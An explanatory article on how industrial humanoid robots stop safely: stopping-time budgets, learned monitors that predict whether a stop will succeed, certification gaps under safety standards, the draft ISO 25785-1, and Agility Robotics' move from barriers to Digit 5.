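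Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit that fell when it lost communication with its safety controller, which was outside the robot. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a safe stop. Before the power goes off, the robot has to reach a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting.

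*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study from Siemens, calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Conventional machines are fail-passive, meaning they become safe when they lose power, but a standing humanoid is safe only while its balance controller works.

The researchers built an ordinary safety system around a Unitree G1 to locate the gap. The G1, a small humanoid, carried a cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m workspace with a light curtain across the open side. When something crossed the curtain, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command by radio to a computer on the robot, which had the balance controller keep the robot standing still.

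Engineers can calculate how often everything up to the radio command will fail, but not how often the robot will fail to respond correctly. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, a pair of heavy-duty switches cuts the power. The pair has $1.45 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, and the whole system has $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$, well within the strictest performance level. The humanoid replaces the switches with proprietary balancing software on an ordinary computer, and nobody has a failure rate for that software.

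The study tentatively compares its standing stop to category 1, but category 2 fits better because the robot needs power for as long as it stands. The difference matters because ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only categories 0 and 1.

### A stopping time that depends on the gait

The separation formula $S = K \cdot T + C$ needs an upper limit for $T$, the time from detection to standstill. The Siemens study lists these times:

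| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| Robot's computer reacts | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The 192 ms is a watchdog limit, after which the robot stops itself if no valid message has arrived. The study's worst case of about 1.1 s uses the measured radio delay of 39 ms. Using the watchdog limit instead raises the total to 1.27 s. At 1.6 m/s a person covers 2.04 m in that time, compared with 0.37 m for the arm that Pereira and colleagues used.

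The last row of the table varies so much because of the gait. With both feet on the ground, a humanoid can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. In a standard simplified model, which treats the robot as a mass moving at speed $v$ and a constant height $z$, the robot has to put its foot this far ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest:

$$d = v \sqrt{z / g}$$

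where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.7 m, $d$ is 13 cm. If the standing foot extends only 10 cm forward, the robot can't stop without another step. Braking harder doesn't help, as it would with an arm, because too abrupt a halt can tip the robot over.

The robot may also be walking towards the person. If it keeps going at 0.5 m/s for the full 1.27 s, it covers another 0.64 m, which brings the distance to 2.67 m before adding $C$. The study limits this term by fixing the robot's speed and the points it walks between. A learned policy that chooses its own route would need external limits on its speed and path. If the robot falls during the stop, its upper body lands more than a metre from its feet, and the formula doesn't include that distance.

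A larger $S$ could cover all of this if somebody could guarantee the 1.0 s. But that is only the longest stop the researchers measured, and a new version of the balancing software could change it. When they cut communication in four ways, three times each, the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 s without falling. The watchdog limit and the longest measured stop add up to 1.19 s, so the slowest trial took longer than these two terms allow. Twelve stops without a fall are also compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22% (at 95% confidence). The researchers therefore treat $S$ as an estimate from measurements and don't claim to have certified it.

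### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a humanoid can't stop safely from every state, a monitor could at least estimate whether it can stop from the present one. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the quantity to estimate as

$$V(x) = P(\text{the robot reaches a stable stand without failure} \mid \text{the stop begins in state } x)$$

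where a failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The stop itself is a fixed learned policy that brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. The researchers trained a monitor for a Unitree G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and releases it:

1. Record the robot's state throughout the task.
2. Load individual moments into a simulator and trigger the stop there.
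3. Label each moment 1 if the stop succeeds and 0 if it fails.
4. Train a neural network to predict the label. Each label is only a yes or no, but the network gets the lowest average error by outputting the probability of success.
5. Find the kinds of states where the network is often wrong, collect more examples there and train again.

The last step, targeted sampling, is the main innovation. Most moments in a normal run are easy to stop from, so sampling them evenly wastes simulations. The table compares targeted sampling with even sampling.

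| Training data | Examples | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs, targeted | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulated runs, even | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulated runs, even, more data | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real runs, targeted | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real runs, even | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real runs, even, more data | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

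In simulation, targeted sampling nearly matched the larger data set with 42% fewer examples. The advantage is less clear on the real robot, because the monitor detected more states in which the robot couldn't stop safely but also raised more false alarms, and a stricter threshold can have the same effect. The real test covered only five runs, and its labels came from simulated stops that began in recorded states, so it doesn't show how often the physical robot would have fallen.

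The stopping policy moves the arms to their set position without any information about the surroundings, and in most failed stops the robot's legs were still while its upper body hit something. The predicted risk accordingly peaked when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and was low while it walked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stops in mid-step, where trouble is likely according to the Siemens study. It does suggest a danger to people, because the arms could hit somebody standing close to the robot.

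Slippery or worn joints hardly affected the monitor, but raising the simulated floor friction cut the share of unstoppable states it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. The researchers explain that on a grippier floor the feet no longer slide a little during a hard stop, so the robot tips over the edges of its feet, a failure missing from the training data. A new floor coating in a factory could have the same effect.

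Sun and colleagues also want the monitor to trigger a stop by itself when $V(x)$ drops below a threshold. This works if the probability of a successful stop falls gradually. If the robot reaches over a conveyor and the probability drops from 95% to 10% between two readings, the monitor triggers a stop that will probably fail. The braking loop for arms avoids this by checking the next step before the robot takes it. Sun and colleagues suggest a separate recovery policy that first returns the robot to a state from which it can stop, but they haven't built one.

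*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a plan for when a safe stop is out of reach. It trains a stopping policy and two estimators. One learns from the outcomes of that policy's stops, much like Sun and colleagues' monitor. The other learns from the robot's physical state with a Hamilton–Jacobi backup, a rule that works backwards from good and bad outcomes. In its standard form, the rule is

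$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max\big\{ \ell(x),\; \max_u V(x') \big\} \Big\}$$

Here $g$ is positive while the robot hasn't failed, $\ell$ is positive once it has stopped safely, and $x'$ is the next state after the command $u$. A state therefore has a positive value if the robot hasn't failed and has either already stopped safely or can move to another state with a positive value.

The robot attempts the stop only if both estimators indicate that it is feasible. Otherwise a damping policy takes over and makes the joints resist motion, so the robot falls more gently than it would without power. Neither the stopping policy nor the estimators depend on what the robot was doing before, so a developer can use them with a new task without retraining them.

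Unlike a false alarm from Sun and colleagues' monitor, which interrupts the work, a false alarm in this design makes a robot collapse when it could have stayed upright. The collapse is a new hazard to anyone beside the robot. Research on controlled falling mostly aims to protect the robot, and a fall that doesn't damage the motors can still break someone's foot.

### A learned check on a learned fallback

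A robot arm's fallback is a braking motion that an engineer can calculate, but these humanoids use a neural network as the fallback and another to predict whether it will work. The safety case therefore depends on neural networks, the kind of component the shield was supposed to guard against.

Sun and colleagues address this with a strict threshold. At the strictest setting they report, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unstoppable states in simulation but also rejected 38% of the stoppable ones. They argue that more than 99% is enough for SIL 2, a reliability grade that roughly matches performance level d. SIL 2 allows a safety function to fail in up to 1% of cases if it is needed at most once a year, but a function in constant use may have at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. With a recognition rate of 99.4%, a monitor that had to recognise one unstoppable state every hour would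 miss one about every 160 hours.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* shares three authors with that paper and appeared a few months later, but it doesn't repeat the claim. It accepts that such a monitor can reduce the risk, but says that a monitor trained on data doesn't by itself supply a certifiable failure rate. Until such a rate is available, it recommends triggering fewer stops, limiting walking speed to what the balance controller can recover from, and physically protecting people from falls.

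Using two estimators, as *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* does, is another way to address this problem. If each estimator wrongly approved 5% of the stops that were bound to fail, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve only 0.25% of those stops. But errors with a common cause, such as an unfamiliar floor, are likely to coincide.

The strongest argument for a learned fallback is that its job is much narrower than the task policy's. It only has to bring the robot to rest, it can stay the same when the task changes, and a simulator can run it millions of times. Real stops are much harder to collect. For a robot that stops ten times an hour, level d would allow at most one fall per ten million stops, if every fall counts as dangerous. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million stops without a fall.

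### The standard for balancing robots

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while standards received less attention. The main standard for robots that have to balance is still a draft. According to the proposal for it, published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

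The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The standard was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) page *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, with consultation under way. It still has to go through a public draft and a vote by national standards bodies. The project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

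Part 1 covers only the robot. A separate Part 2 will cover integrating it into a workplace, including questions such as its distance to people. The draft excludes homes and other places outside industry. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids, so it won't specify what a humanoid should do with a beaker of acid when it has to stop.

### How workplaces separate humanoids from people

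For now, the usual solution is to separate the robot from people with a physical barrier. Agility Robotics, which is helping to write the new standard, says that all the humanoids it has deployed work behind barriers because their onboard safety controller and category 1 stop weren't enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. Barriers also limit the work a robot can do, since it can't share a table or an aisle with anyone. The company's chief business officer told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026).

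Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as its first model to work without barriers. The robot is meant to detect people nearby and stop or sit down if needed, and it gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Sitting down takes longer than stopping upright, but a seated robot has much less far to fall. The company calls its goal "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance, so the robot still needs a reliable stopping time.

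Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027. Customers will also get a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot, and systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. Those systems could detect someone behind a shelf early enough for the robot to stop slowly. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so this record can't show how safely Digit 5 will stop near people.
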